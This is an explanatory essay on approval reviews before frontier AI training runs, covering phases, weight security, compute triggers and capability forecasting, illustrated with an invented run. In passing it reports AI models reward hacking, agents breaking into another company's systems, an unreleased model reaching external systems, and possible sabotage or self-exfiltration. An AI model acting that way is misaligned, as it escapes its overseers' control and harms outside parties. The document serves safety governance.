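# Approval reviews before frontier AI training runs

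## What is decided before a training run starts

An approval review is a formal review that an AI company conducts before it starts training a very large model, or before the training enters a new phase. The reviewers can approve the run, approve it with conditions, delay it or reject it. The model does not exist yet, so they cannot test it and have to rely on forecasts of what it will be able to do and on the company's plans for keeping it secure and under control. A decision that a run may not start or continue until the company has met certain conditions is called a hold.

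The reviews concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Someone senior has to approve spending on that scale even if nobody is considering safety. An approval review adds a check on the company's protections to that business decision.

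### Weights, checkpoints and FLOP

A frontier model is a neural network, which is made of simple processing units connected to one another. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training consists of showing the network examples or setting it tasks, and adjusting the weights a little each time so that it does better. By the end, everything the network has learned is in the weights, which are stored as computer files. Anyone who copies these files has the model. Weight security means the measures that keep outsiders and insiders from copying them.

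Companies save a model's weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Engineers use checkpoints to restart after a hardware failure, and testers can use them to track the model's progress. A thief can also use a checkpoint, and one from the last week of a run is nearly as good as the finished model.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers, that go into it. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the blog Inside Privacy. Eight billion people each doing one operation a second would need about 400 million years to do that many. A run ten times larger would occupy at least 200,000 AI chips, according to an estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had around 500,000 chips in total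 at the time.

### From plan to release

A frontier model's life cycle is easiest to follow with dates. Run X is an invented training run, as are its company and all its numbers.

| Phase | Run X | What exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | until 1 March 2027 | data, code, small test models |
| Pretraining | 1 March to 29 June 2027 (120 days) | checkpoints, then a complete base model |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) phase | 29 June to 1 September 2027 (64 days) | a model that can carry out tasks with tools |
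| Internal deployment | from 1 September 2027 | a model in daily use by the company's staff |
| Release | 1 November 2027 | a model open to the public |

During planning, the company settles the design and gathers and cleans the data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, describes the final run as the last step in a long and expensive exploration. Companies first run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. In February 2027 the Run X model does not exist yet, so most of the reviewers' evidence will come from small related models and the company's previous model. A thief could steal research secrets at this stage, but not the model. The other danger is that the company may reserve chips and promise a product before anyone has checked whether the protections can be ready in time.

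Pretraining is the first and usually the longest phase of training. The model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples, which produces a "base model" with broad but unrefined knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, if the leaked data cited by Transformer are right. Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a company would do better to wait and start with newer ones. Run X, at 120 days, is well under that limit.

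The main risks in pretraining are theft and unexpected capabilities. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of safety practices for AI companies, warns that thieves may get a model before its developer has applied important safeguards. A base model is the obvious example, since nobody has yet trained it to refuse requests. It may also have capabilities that nobody predicted.

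(The word itself causes trouble. Pretraining is a phase of training, and by the time it begins the run has started. But people also write "pre-training" when they mean "before training". The UK government managed both in one sentence, recommending that companies evaluate a model "during pre-training" to find errors in their "pretraining predictions". Here pretraining always means the phase.)

In the RL phase, the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a system for running code, and receives rewards for good results. Much of the recent progress has come from this phase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to techniques used after pretraining and to extra computing power when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from making models bigger. A forecast that considered only the base model would therefore miss a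 good part of what Run X's model will be able to do by September.

The RL phase also brings a new kind of risk because the model is now acting. It may learn to collect rewards without doing what its trainers wanted (reward hacking), and it may act outside its test environment. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had regarded frontier RL runs and internal deployments as its highest-risk work, because they can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. It published this in August 2026, a month after its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. It had also stopped RL training on its latest models for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety.

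Training safeguards protect against what a model does while it is still in training, mainly by isolating it from outside systems and monitoring its actions. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it should train frontier models without live internet access and that isolation alone is not enough to contain highly capable ones.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, before or without a public release. Staff start giving the model real work, which means giving it access to code, documents and perhaps the systems that guard its weights. Outsiders see little of this. If a company cancelled the release of Run X on 31 October, the model could already have been doing harm inside the company for two months.

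After release, the phase the public knows, customers use the model through a chat window or their own software, and some will try to misuse it. Deployment safeguards are protections for a model in use, such as filters that block dangerous requests and limits on who gets access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Some developers also publish the weights, and then nobody can recall the model.

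In practice, developers overlap the phases in the table and go back to earlier ones, but the order is still accurate enough to plan by.

### The three questions

Reviewers of a frontier training run have to judge what the model will probably be able to do, whether its weights will be secure enough once they are worth stealing, and whether each of the other safeguards will be ready by the time the company needs it.

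Everything else depends on the forecast of the model's abilities. Companies usually make this forecast concrete with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, beyond which the company must have stronger protections. One example is the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The reviewers need to know how likely Run X is to cross such a threshold, and roughly when, because crossing it in May, halfway through pretraining, calls for different preparations than crossing it in August.

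Run X's weights need adequate security by the time a checkpoint is good enough to be worth stealing, which will happen sometime during the 120 days of pretraining. Securing them by 1 November, when the public gets the model, would be too late, and even 29 June may be too late. What counts as adequate depends on the attacker, so companies and researchers use security levels, which are grades of weight security named after the kind of attacker each should withstand, from amateurs to state intelligence services.

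The remaining safeguards have their own deadlines. Run X needs isolation and monitoring by 29 June, when the model starts to act; controls on what it can reach inside the company by 1 September; and filters against public misuse by 1 November. A run can fail review on any one safeguard. For example, a company that plans excellent filters for November but will have only ordinary office security in May has no good case for starting on 1 March.

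### Where the idea came from

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described an early version of an approval review in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued partly that it is risky to wait and see, because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. Most of the standards they proposed apply at or after deployment. But in a short list of additional practices they called "nascent", they suggested that developers predict a model's capabilities before training it, partly by experimenting on small versions, and make the start of training conditional on safety and security milestones where necessary. They did not specify who would decide or what the milestones would be.

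In October 2023, a few days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government set out a more detailed list of optional practices for AI companies. One was to explain to the authorities, before training, why the run was "sufficiently low-risk to execute". The company would include the maximum computing power it planned to use, evidence from small models, the dangerous capabilities it expected and its plans for testing. The government said a review at release is not enough because training a high-risk system could do harm even if the company never releases it, since the model may leak or be stolen.

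Companies were meanwhile publishing their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks, which link capability thresholds to required protections. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first pilot came that September, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks are based on if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if necessary.

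Karnofsky's worked example bears on decisions made before training. In it, X is the ability to guide a malicious actor through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Anyone who holds the weights can strip out a model's training to refuse, so good filters do not help if the weights get out. The developer therefore must not deploy such a model "or even store" it until it can protect the weights. Training a model means storing it, so a developer who takes the commitment seriously has to think about the protections, Y, before the run produces X. But the commitment is triggered by a test on an existing model, perhaps with a safety margin, and reviewers on 1 March have only a forecast of whether the run will produce X.

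Since then OpenAI has moved some way towards reviews between phases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier RL run. It based this documentation on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI called that standard aspirational for AI. By November OpenAI was describing a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers.

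### Why the answers are wanted before the start

Protections can take longer to build than a model takes to train. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky imagines a company that expects a dangerous capability years ahead and staffs its security and safeguards teams accordingly. Epoch AI estimates that the longest training run that makes sense is about nine months. So if Run X needs a year-long security project, the company had to begin it in 2026, because April would be too late even if the company rushed.

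It is harder to determine how long the work actually takes. About a month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had taken substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that a significant number of workloads were still on pause. That work covered only the research environment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, postponed its next pretraining by at least six weeks. Neither case measures how long a full set of protections takes to build, but they do show that even partial work takes weeks or months at rich companies in a hurry.

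The other reason to decide before training is that a finished model creates pressure to use it. The company has spent the money, its customers are waiting and a rival may be only a few months behind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) named market pressure as one factor in how long safety efforts at the AI companies will last. In the same article Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described good pacing as companies giving themselves "enough time" to reach reasonable safety standards. That is easier before training, when a hold leaves some chips idle or on other work, than after the model is built. If the company rejects a finished model, somebody still has to guard the weights. Companies do sometimes hold back a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

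The serious objection to reviewing before training is that reviewers know least then. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded that identifying risks in advance is "far from straightforward". Just before release there is an actual model to test, and a company has to choose how much of its reviewing to do at each stage. Still, an imprecise forecast can be useful. If a threshold falls anywhere within the plausible range for Run X, and the matching protection will not exist until 2028, the reviewers know enough to object. The dangerous error is a forecast that is too low, because then nobody builds the protection. The UK government recommended testing the model at checkpoints agreed beforehand, comparing the results with the predictions, and being ready to pause the run.

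## Which runs to review, and at which points

Because reviewers know little about a model before it is trained, a company could hold its one serious review shortly before release, when reviewers can test the finished model instead of guessing about it.

### Before release or before training

There is a good case for waiting to review a model until it is finished. Testers can then give it dangerous tasks to see whether it succeeds and try to break its refusals, and engineers can build filters around the abilities it has rather than the ones somebody guessed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that it had not been at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which stage of its progress in pretraining. If the people building the models can't predict this, reviewers with a few small test models are unlikely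 to do much better.

A false alarm can also do harm. Mathur reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week postponement substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company that delayed a harmless run for that long would lose ground with no safety benefit, perhaps to a less careful rival. And the public can't use a model until its release, so a company that finds a problem before then can decline to sell it.

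Many industries test products before sale. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) gives the examples of crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices, and accepts that this makes sense where the main risk is to the customer. Some AI companies' rules are also tied to deployment. For example, the risk assessment process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies to models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

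METR objected that AI is different from that kind of product because merely possessing a powerful model can endanger people who never bought anything. Somebody may steal the weights. Employees may misuse the model, and METR thought that society probably doesn't want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use such a system. The model may also pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company, and it could do this even during training. Testing the model later would not prevent harm that had already happened.

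METR makes its most useful point in a footnote. A company can take a model offline if customers misuse it, or cut off access if staff do, but stopping a training run leaves the weights on disk. Deleting them would destroy work worth hundreds of millions of dollars and would not remove any copy already stolen.

METR gave no example of a stolen frontier model, so that part of its argument rests on reasoning about who would want one. There is now evidence for the part about misbehaviour. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal cyber testing in the summer of 2026. This makes it hard to argue that a model poses no risk to the public before its release.

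Forecasts are still weak, but how much that matters depends on what they are for. To decide in February whether Run X needs strong weight security, reviewers need to know whether intelligence services will want the model, and for a run near the frontier they almost certainly will. Reviewers don't need to know whether it will be able to help with a particular step in making a pathogen. Deciding how strong the security has to be is harder, because that depends on which thresholds the model crosses, so a poor forecast matters more. Filters against public misuse are easier to handle. Their design can't be finished in February, but they aren't due until November.

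A company needs to review before training and again before release. METR called testing before deployment "likely a necessary measure" but said it is not enough. Skipping the early review is worse than skipping the later one. The company can delay a launch if reviewers find poor filters just before release, but if they discover poor weight security only then, a thief may already have had months to take a checkpoint.

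Of the twelve published company safety policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Like Karnofsky's if-then commitments, though, these conditions mostly take effect only after a dangerous capability has emerged.

### One review or several

The two reviews in the Run X plan leave a gap of eight months, during which the model learns to use tools and the company starts using it internally. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to fill such gaps, proposed by a group of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They suggested sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with protections fixed in advance for each tier, and repeating the sorting at set points in a system's life.

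Before pretraining, the company would forecast the model's abilities from the computing power, data and design used to build it, and assign it a preliminary tier. The company would start protecting the weights from theft immediately and use the forecast to plan later protections, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Testers would examine checkpoints during pretraining, partly to check whether the forecast was reasonable. They would then examine the base model and the model produced by later training. After release, the company would review the model again if the threat changed, for example if someone found a new way around the safeguards.

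All this came out of a discussion among experts, who said a full standard needed more work, so it isn't evidence that the scheme works in practice. Caputo and colleagues wanted each tier to include a safety buffer, so that a borderline system doesn't land in a tier that is too low, with a larger buffer where measurement is less certain. Measurement is least certain before pretraining, so by that logic the company should treat Run X's model on 1 March as somewhat more dangerous than its best guess suggests.

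Run X would have four reviews on this approach.

| Review before | Date | Evidence available | What a hold can still prevent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 1 March 2027 | forecasts, small test models, the company's previous model | the weights coming into existence |
| RL phase | 29 June 2027 | tests on late checkpoints | a model acting with tools during training |
| Internal deployment | 1 September 2027 | the trained model and records of what it did in the RL phase | misuse by staff; a model loose in the company's systems |
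| Release | 1 November 2027 | the same model after two months of internal use | misuse by the public |

Companies have already imposed holds at each of these points, though not all on the same model. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier RL run while it strengthened safeguards, eWeek reported. In the autumn Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model, limited internal use of another model while testing continued, and delayed the general release of some advanced models, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. A single review before release would have come too late for most of these decisions.

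The written rules have more gaps. OpenAI requires safety reviews between stages, but pretraining takes place inside what it calls the research stage, so those reviews don't cover the start of pretraining. The company's September guidelines on safety documentation cover only RL training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. Amodei has proposed legislation that, as Mathur described it, would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training a new frontier model, and also before they deploy it internally.

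Anthropic is experimenting with another decision point. It plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to improve future ones, so that researchers can examine it first, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for such work, according to Sambad English. If Run X's company started counting on 1 September, a 14-day wait would end on 15 September and a 90-day wait on 30 November. With the 90-day wait, the public would get the model a month before the company's own researchers could use it to develop the next one. That order can make sense because a customer using a chat window can't change the next model's training code.

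More reviews aren't always better. They take up the time of the same few experts, and each group of reviewers can be tempted to rely on the next to catch whatever it lets through. This temptation is greatest at the first review, where there is the least evidence. Timing also matters, because Run X goes straight from pretraining into the RL phase on 29 June. If testers started only then, 200,000 chips would be idle for this run, which is 1.4 million chip-days a week. To avoid that, testers would have to test a checkpoint from around 9 June, day 100, and then confirm that the final weights are not much more capable. The reviews before internal deployment and before release look at the same model, so testers could do most of the work for both in August.

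### What should trigger a review

AI companies run large numbers of small experiments, and formally reviewing each one would waste time. They need a rule for identifying which runs are important enough to review, and they must be able to apply it before a run starts.

The simplest rule uses raw compute, meaning the total FLOP that the run will consume. Anyone with the plan for Run X can do the sum. The company has 200,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, so the whole cluster could do 2 × 10^20 a second at full speed. Chips don't reach full speed in training because they wait for data, for one another and for repairs. At 40% utilisation the cluster does 8 × 10^19 a second. Pretraining lasts 120 days, or about 10.4 million seconds, so

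200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 10,368,000 ≈ 8.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

All the inputs in this example are invented. If the same chips ran at the same rate through the 64-day RL phase, they would add another 4.4 × 10^26 operations, so a company that counted only pretraining would leave out about a third of the total.

The main advantage of raw compute is that the company knows it early, because it reserves the chips months ahead. Outsiders can also check it roughly, which is one reason some laws use it. But the figure depends on the assumed utilisation. Run X comes to 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and just over 10^27 at 50%. If the company reviewed only runs above 10^27, a planner could keep Run X out of review by choosing a pessimistic utilisation figure. The rule also has to state which numerical precision it counts, because chips do more operations per second on shorter, less exact numbers. A threshold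 set well below the runs it is meant to catch is safer. A threshold of 5 × 10^26, also invented, would catch Run X at any of these utilisation rates.

A deeper problem is that training methods improve each year, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model. Some people therefore use "effective compute", which adjusts for this. Engineers train small models with the old and new methods, find how many times less compute the new methods need for the same result, and multiply the raw figure by that factor. Suppose that the previous model from Run X's company took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and that the company's methods are now twice as efficient. Run X is about four times as large in raw compute and eight times as large in effective compute, so a rule such as "review anything five times the last reviewed model" would cover it only if the rule used effective compute. But only the company can measure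 the efficiency gain. The results of its small experiments may not hold at full size, and it has a reason to understate the gain.

Pachocki's proposal is based on the result of pretraining rather than the inputs. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To compute log-perplexity, also known as the loss, engineers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over a long text. A lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, which are usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 means about 2.1.

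According to Pachocki, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same month, proposed that the conditions for passing the first of these limits should focus on monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Nobody has yet said where the first limit would be, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki gave neither a limit nor a date.

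Loss has an advantage over raw compute because it automatically accounts for better methods. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quoted a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thought it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. But before pretraining, a company can only predict the loss, so loss would work better as a trigger for a review during the run. For example, if the checkpoint on day 70 reached a loss of 0.70, the company would stop and review, although by then it would have weights to guard.

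Comparing companies is also difficult. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, PYMNTS reported, and Pachocki acknowledged the problem. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal codebase, and it can't score a rival's model on that code unless one company gives the other something private. This matters less to a company that uses loss only to compare its own models.

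### Runs that slip through

A company could follow any of these rules honestly and still miss a dangerous run. Under the invented threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, it could pretrain for 60 days, save a checkpoint, change the mix of data and treat the next 60 days as a separate project. Each half would use about 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP and escape review, yet the final weights would be much the same as if training had never stopped. This could happen by accident, because engineers often restart runs. Counting all the compute used to train a set of weights since random initialization, across all projects, would bring such runs under review.

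Counting all training compute doesn't solve the problem of old base models. The company might take its previous model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and put it through a long new RL phase using 1.5 × 10^26. The total would still be under the threshold, but the result could be far more capable than the original. Pachocki conceded that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases abilities without reducing perplexity at all. On thezvi's reading of the published scores, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining although almost three years separate them, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. He noted that a change in how the models divide text into tokens might distort the comparison. Unless that explains the pattern, a company that reviewed only improvements in pretraining would have missed almost three years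 of progress.

Compute is hardest to count when a model trains on data that another model generated. A strong model can write millions of worked examples, and a new model can learn many of its abilities from them with far less compute than the strong model needed. The new run's total excludes the FLOP used to write the examples and to train the strong model. Adding the compute used to write them is easy. Adding the strong model's own training is fairer, but then the company has to ask which models helped to train that one, and so on back to a time before the web contained much AI-written text. Most companies would not trace the chain that far. A simpler rule would be to treat heavy use of a stronger model's output as a reason for review in itself.

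That trigger is based on a change of method. Others of this kind might be an RL phase twice as long as the last one, a new kind of tool for the model to use, or a technique that makes its reasoning harder to monitor. According to Mathur, Anthropic similarly assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before it builds them into training. But engineers change their methods constantly, and the people best placed to judge whether a change is significant are often the ones waiting to use it. The company should therefore list in advance which changes count, as it does with capability thresholds.

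The last kind of trigger, and the closest to what reviewers care about, is a forecast that the model will come near a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, describes a further threshold in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Companies use this "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to decide whether a model that has crossed a capability threshold can safely be trained further or released to customers once safeguards are in place. A forecast that Run X will reach a capability threshold would be a reason to open the review, and the reviewers would then have to decide whether the planned safeguards make the run acceptable.

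Using the forecast to decide which runs to review is partly circular, because checking the forecast is one of the reviewers' main jobs. A team that was too optimistic about its run could avoid review because of its own forecast. A forecast should therefore be able to add a run to the review list but never remove one. The same goes for the other triggers, and any one of them could reasonably be enough to open a review. If a review proves unnecessary, it can be short. Run X would qualify on raw compute, effective compute and probably the forecast. The long RL phase on an old base model would qualify only because its method had changed.

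### When to open the review

A review that opens in February for a run starting on 1 March can approve or delay the run, but it can't do much to get the protections ready, because that work is hard to fit into the last month. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic postponed a run to allow more time for such work. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company wanted the extra weeks to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". No incident had forced the delay; Amodei said that the aim was a higher standard of safety. According to Mathur, the work included building highly restricted computing clusters and moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

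Run X's company opens its review on 1 September 2026 (also an invented date), six months before the planned start. It has reserved the chips and can already calculate how much compute the run will use, which is another reason to keep raw compute among the triggers. Pretraining will be halfway through at the end of April 2027, when a checkpoint may already be worth stealing. The company therefore has eight months from the start of the review to put security in place. Any security project that takes longer has to be under way before the review opens, or the start date has to move.

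Opening the review a year earlier would give more time, but the forecast would be worse because the engineers would still be changing the design. The reviewers can accept a rough forecast in September because its purpose is to get the slow work started. The company trains its small test models over the autumn, and the reviewers decide in mid-February using a better forecast. If the engineers double the length of the RL phase in December, the reviewers must also account for that.

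## Forecasting what the model will be able to do

The Run X reviewers use a rough forecast in September 2026, and a better one follows in mid-February. Both have to give, for each capability threshold, the chance that the model will have crossed it by a certain date. Because nobody can calculate that directly from a training plan, forecasters either predict something they can predict well, such as training loss, and use it to estimate dangerous abilities, or they measure how fast past models improved and assume the next one will continue the trend.

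### Predicting the loss

Loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, falls smoothly as engineers put more compute into pretraining. Engineers call the curve a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a common form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute and L(C) is the loss at the end of the run. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the company used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Engineers find a, b and c by training a series of small models and fitting the curve to their losses.

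OpenAI did this with models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was highly accurate.

A more detailed version of the formula helps engineers decide how to spend their compute. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the best-known work on the subject, gives the loss as

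L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the loss that nobody can remove. The second term is the loss from too small a model, and the third is the loss from too little data. For the original paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), researchers trained over 400 models to estimate these quantities. They calculated that the compute used for an earlier model, Gopher, should have gone into a model a quarter of the size trained on four times as many tokens. They then trained such a model, Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher.

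Run X's loss is therefore fairly easy to forecast. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that leave out the constant c find that loss falls as compute to the power −0.05. Each doubling of compute then cuts the loss by about 3.4%. Suppose that the company's previous model had a loss of 0.75 (an invented figure). Run X uses about eight times as much effective compute, so its loss should be about

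0.75 × 8^−0.05 ≈ 0.68.

With raw compute, which is only four times larger, the forecast is 0.70. The two forecasts look close because the curve is so flat. Cutting the loss by 2% takes about 50% more compute, so a forecast that is wrong by 2% could also be wrong about many other things.

Loss is predictable partly because it is an average over a huge number of tokens, so surprises on one kind of text hardly change it, but a particular ability may depend on a tiny fraction of those tokens. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) contrasts the well-established scaling laws for loss with the much less conclusive research on specific abilities. Run X's reviewers have a good forecast that puts the model in the range where Pachocki expects more transformative abilities, but they still don't know whether it will be able to hack a bank.

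### Small trial runs

To forecast test scores instead of loss, engineers can train a series of small versions of Run X with the same data and methods, each several times larger than the last. They give every version the same test, fit a curve to the scores, extend it to Run X's full size and write down the prediction before the full run starts.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. Among those models, the average negative logarithm of the pass rate fell roughly as a power of compute. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and its predictions were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because it could only use problems that the smaller models sometimes solved.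 That is a serious omission if the purpose is to spot new abilities, because the method has no trend to extrapolate when every small model scores zero.

Researchers can test how far ahead such forecasts are reliable by backtesting, or predicting an existing large model's result using only smaller models. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, did this with school mathematics problems and Pythia, a family of eight open models. Their forecasts were reliable only if the largest of the smaller models had used at least about 1/100 of the target's compute. Above that threshold, the relative error levelled off at about 10%. Below it, the error grew and the fitted curve kept changing shape.

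When Schaeffer and colleagues let the model make 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, they needed a model with about 1/30 of the compute. That matters for hacking, where an attacker can often keep trying. They also predicted scores from the probability a model assigned to a written correct solution. This relationship stayed stable even when they used models with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the forecasts were no better overall.

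Under the 1/100 rule, Run X's company needs a trial run of about 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would occupy the whole cluster for 1.2 days. Adding runs at 1/300 and 1/1,000 brings the total to less than two days, so the time needed is a poor reason to skip them. The evidence for the rule itself is weaker, because the largest Pythia model used about 1/40,000 of Run X's compute, and nobody has shown that a rule for school mathematics on models of that size holds at the frontier.

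The RL phase is harder to forecast, because a trial of pretraining doesn't include it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted curves to early checkpoints of an open model, OLMo-3-7B, and extended them to forecast later ones. The forecasts reached about four times the observed compute in pretraining, but only about twice in later training. Run X has no RL checkpoints in February, so its reviewers would have to rely on those from the previous model or from small trial models. The small models might fail at nearly every task, and the engineers would then learn little about how RL would improve a large one.

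Engineers have also begun to use language models as forecasters. In an example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a language model given a run's settings and the first part of its loss curve predicted the rest of the curve with an average error of 0.045. When the model was given only the first part of the curve, the error was 0.58. The run was tiny, with a one-layer network, and this method can't be used until training has started.

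### From compute to test scores

A company can also learn from other people's models. A researcher called Owen collected public models from several families, estimated the compute used for each and fitted an S-shaped curve to their test scores. The curve is flat while models are hopeless at a test, steep as they learn it and flat again near full marks. In symbols, for a model with compute C and error rate E,

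σ⁻¹(E) = β log C + α

where σ⁻¹ turns a rate between 0 and 1 into its log-odds, and β and α come from the data. The forecaster puts in the planned compute and gets out an error rate. The weakness is that developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so a company with better methods than average will beat the curve.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way around this by making the existing models' test scores the main input:

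1. They collected the scores of 77 public models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.
2. They compressed each model's scores into three numbers, S, which together captured about 97% of the differences between models. The first number alone, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80%.
3. Within each family of models, they checked that S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.
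4. They fitted an S-shaped curve from S to the harder ability that they wanted to predict.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the weaker models and tested them on the stronger ones. The method used only data from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's scores on tests of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps. It also predicted scores well on several tests where earlier researchers had found sudden jumps. Ruan and colleagues published their predictions in May 2024, and four months later the curves still predicted scores well for 20 newer models, including one far larger than most of the original models.

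This is good evidence that test scores move together. It helps less with Run X, because Run X's model has no scores yet. The forecaster first has to predict S from compute, using the handful of models the company has already trained, so much of the original uncertainty remains. The models in the study also predate the long RL phases that have produced much of the recent progress.

A later backtest gives some idea of how quickly such curves go out of date. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated, for each level of pretraining compute, the score that only the best 2% of models exceeded. They then checked the estimates against models released later. On four of six tests, the share of newer models exceeding that score was within two percentage points of the expected share. On hard mathematics, newer models kept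 exceeding it, so a forecast based on the old curve would have been too low.

Zhang and colleagues checked only levels of compute that the older models had already covered, to avoid extrapolating, but a frontier run is by definition an extrapolation. They also found that base models were close to the limit on knowledge tests but far below it on mathematics and following instructions, so it is harder to tell from a base model how well the finished model will reason.

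Even a perfect forecast of test scores wouldn't be enough, because, as Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* acknowledges, developers can't yet reliably predict how an improvement on a benchmark will translate into real-world abilities. A model may answer questions about laboratory methods better than a virologist and still be little help to a novice doing the lab work, or it may lack only one skill needed to help and gain it in the next training run. When a team expects a planned model to go well beyond the frontier, the Forum recommends working out with experts beforehand how someone might use it to do harm. This could lead to closer monitoring, extra safeguards or changes to the training data.

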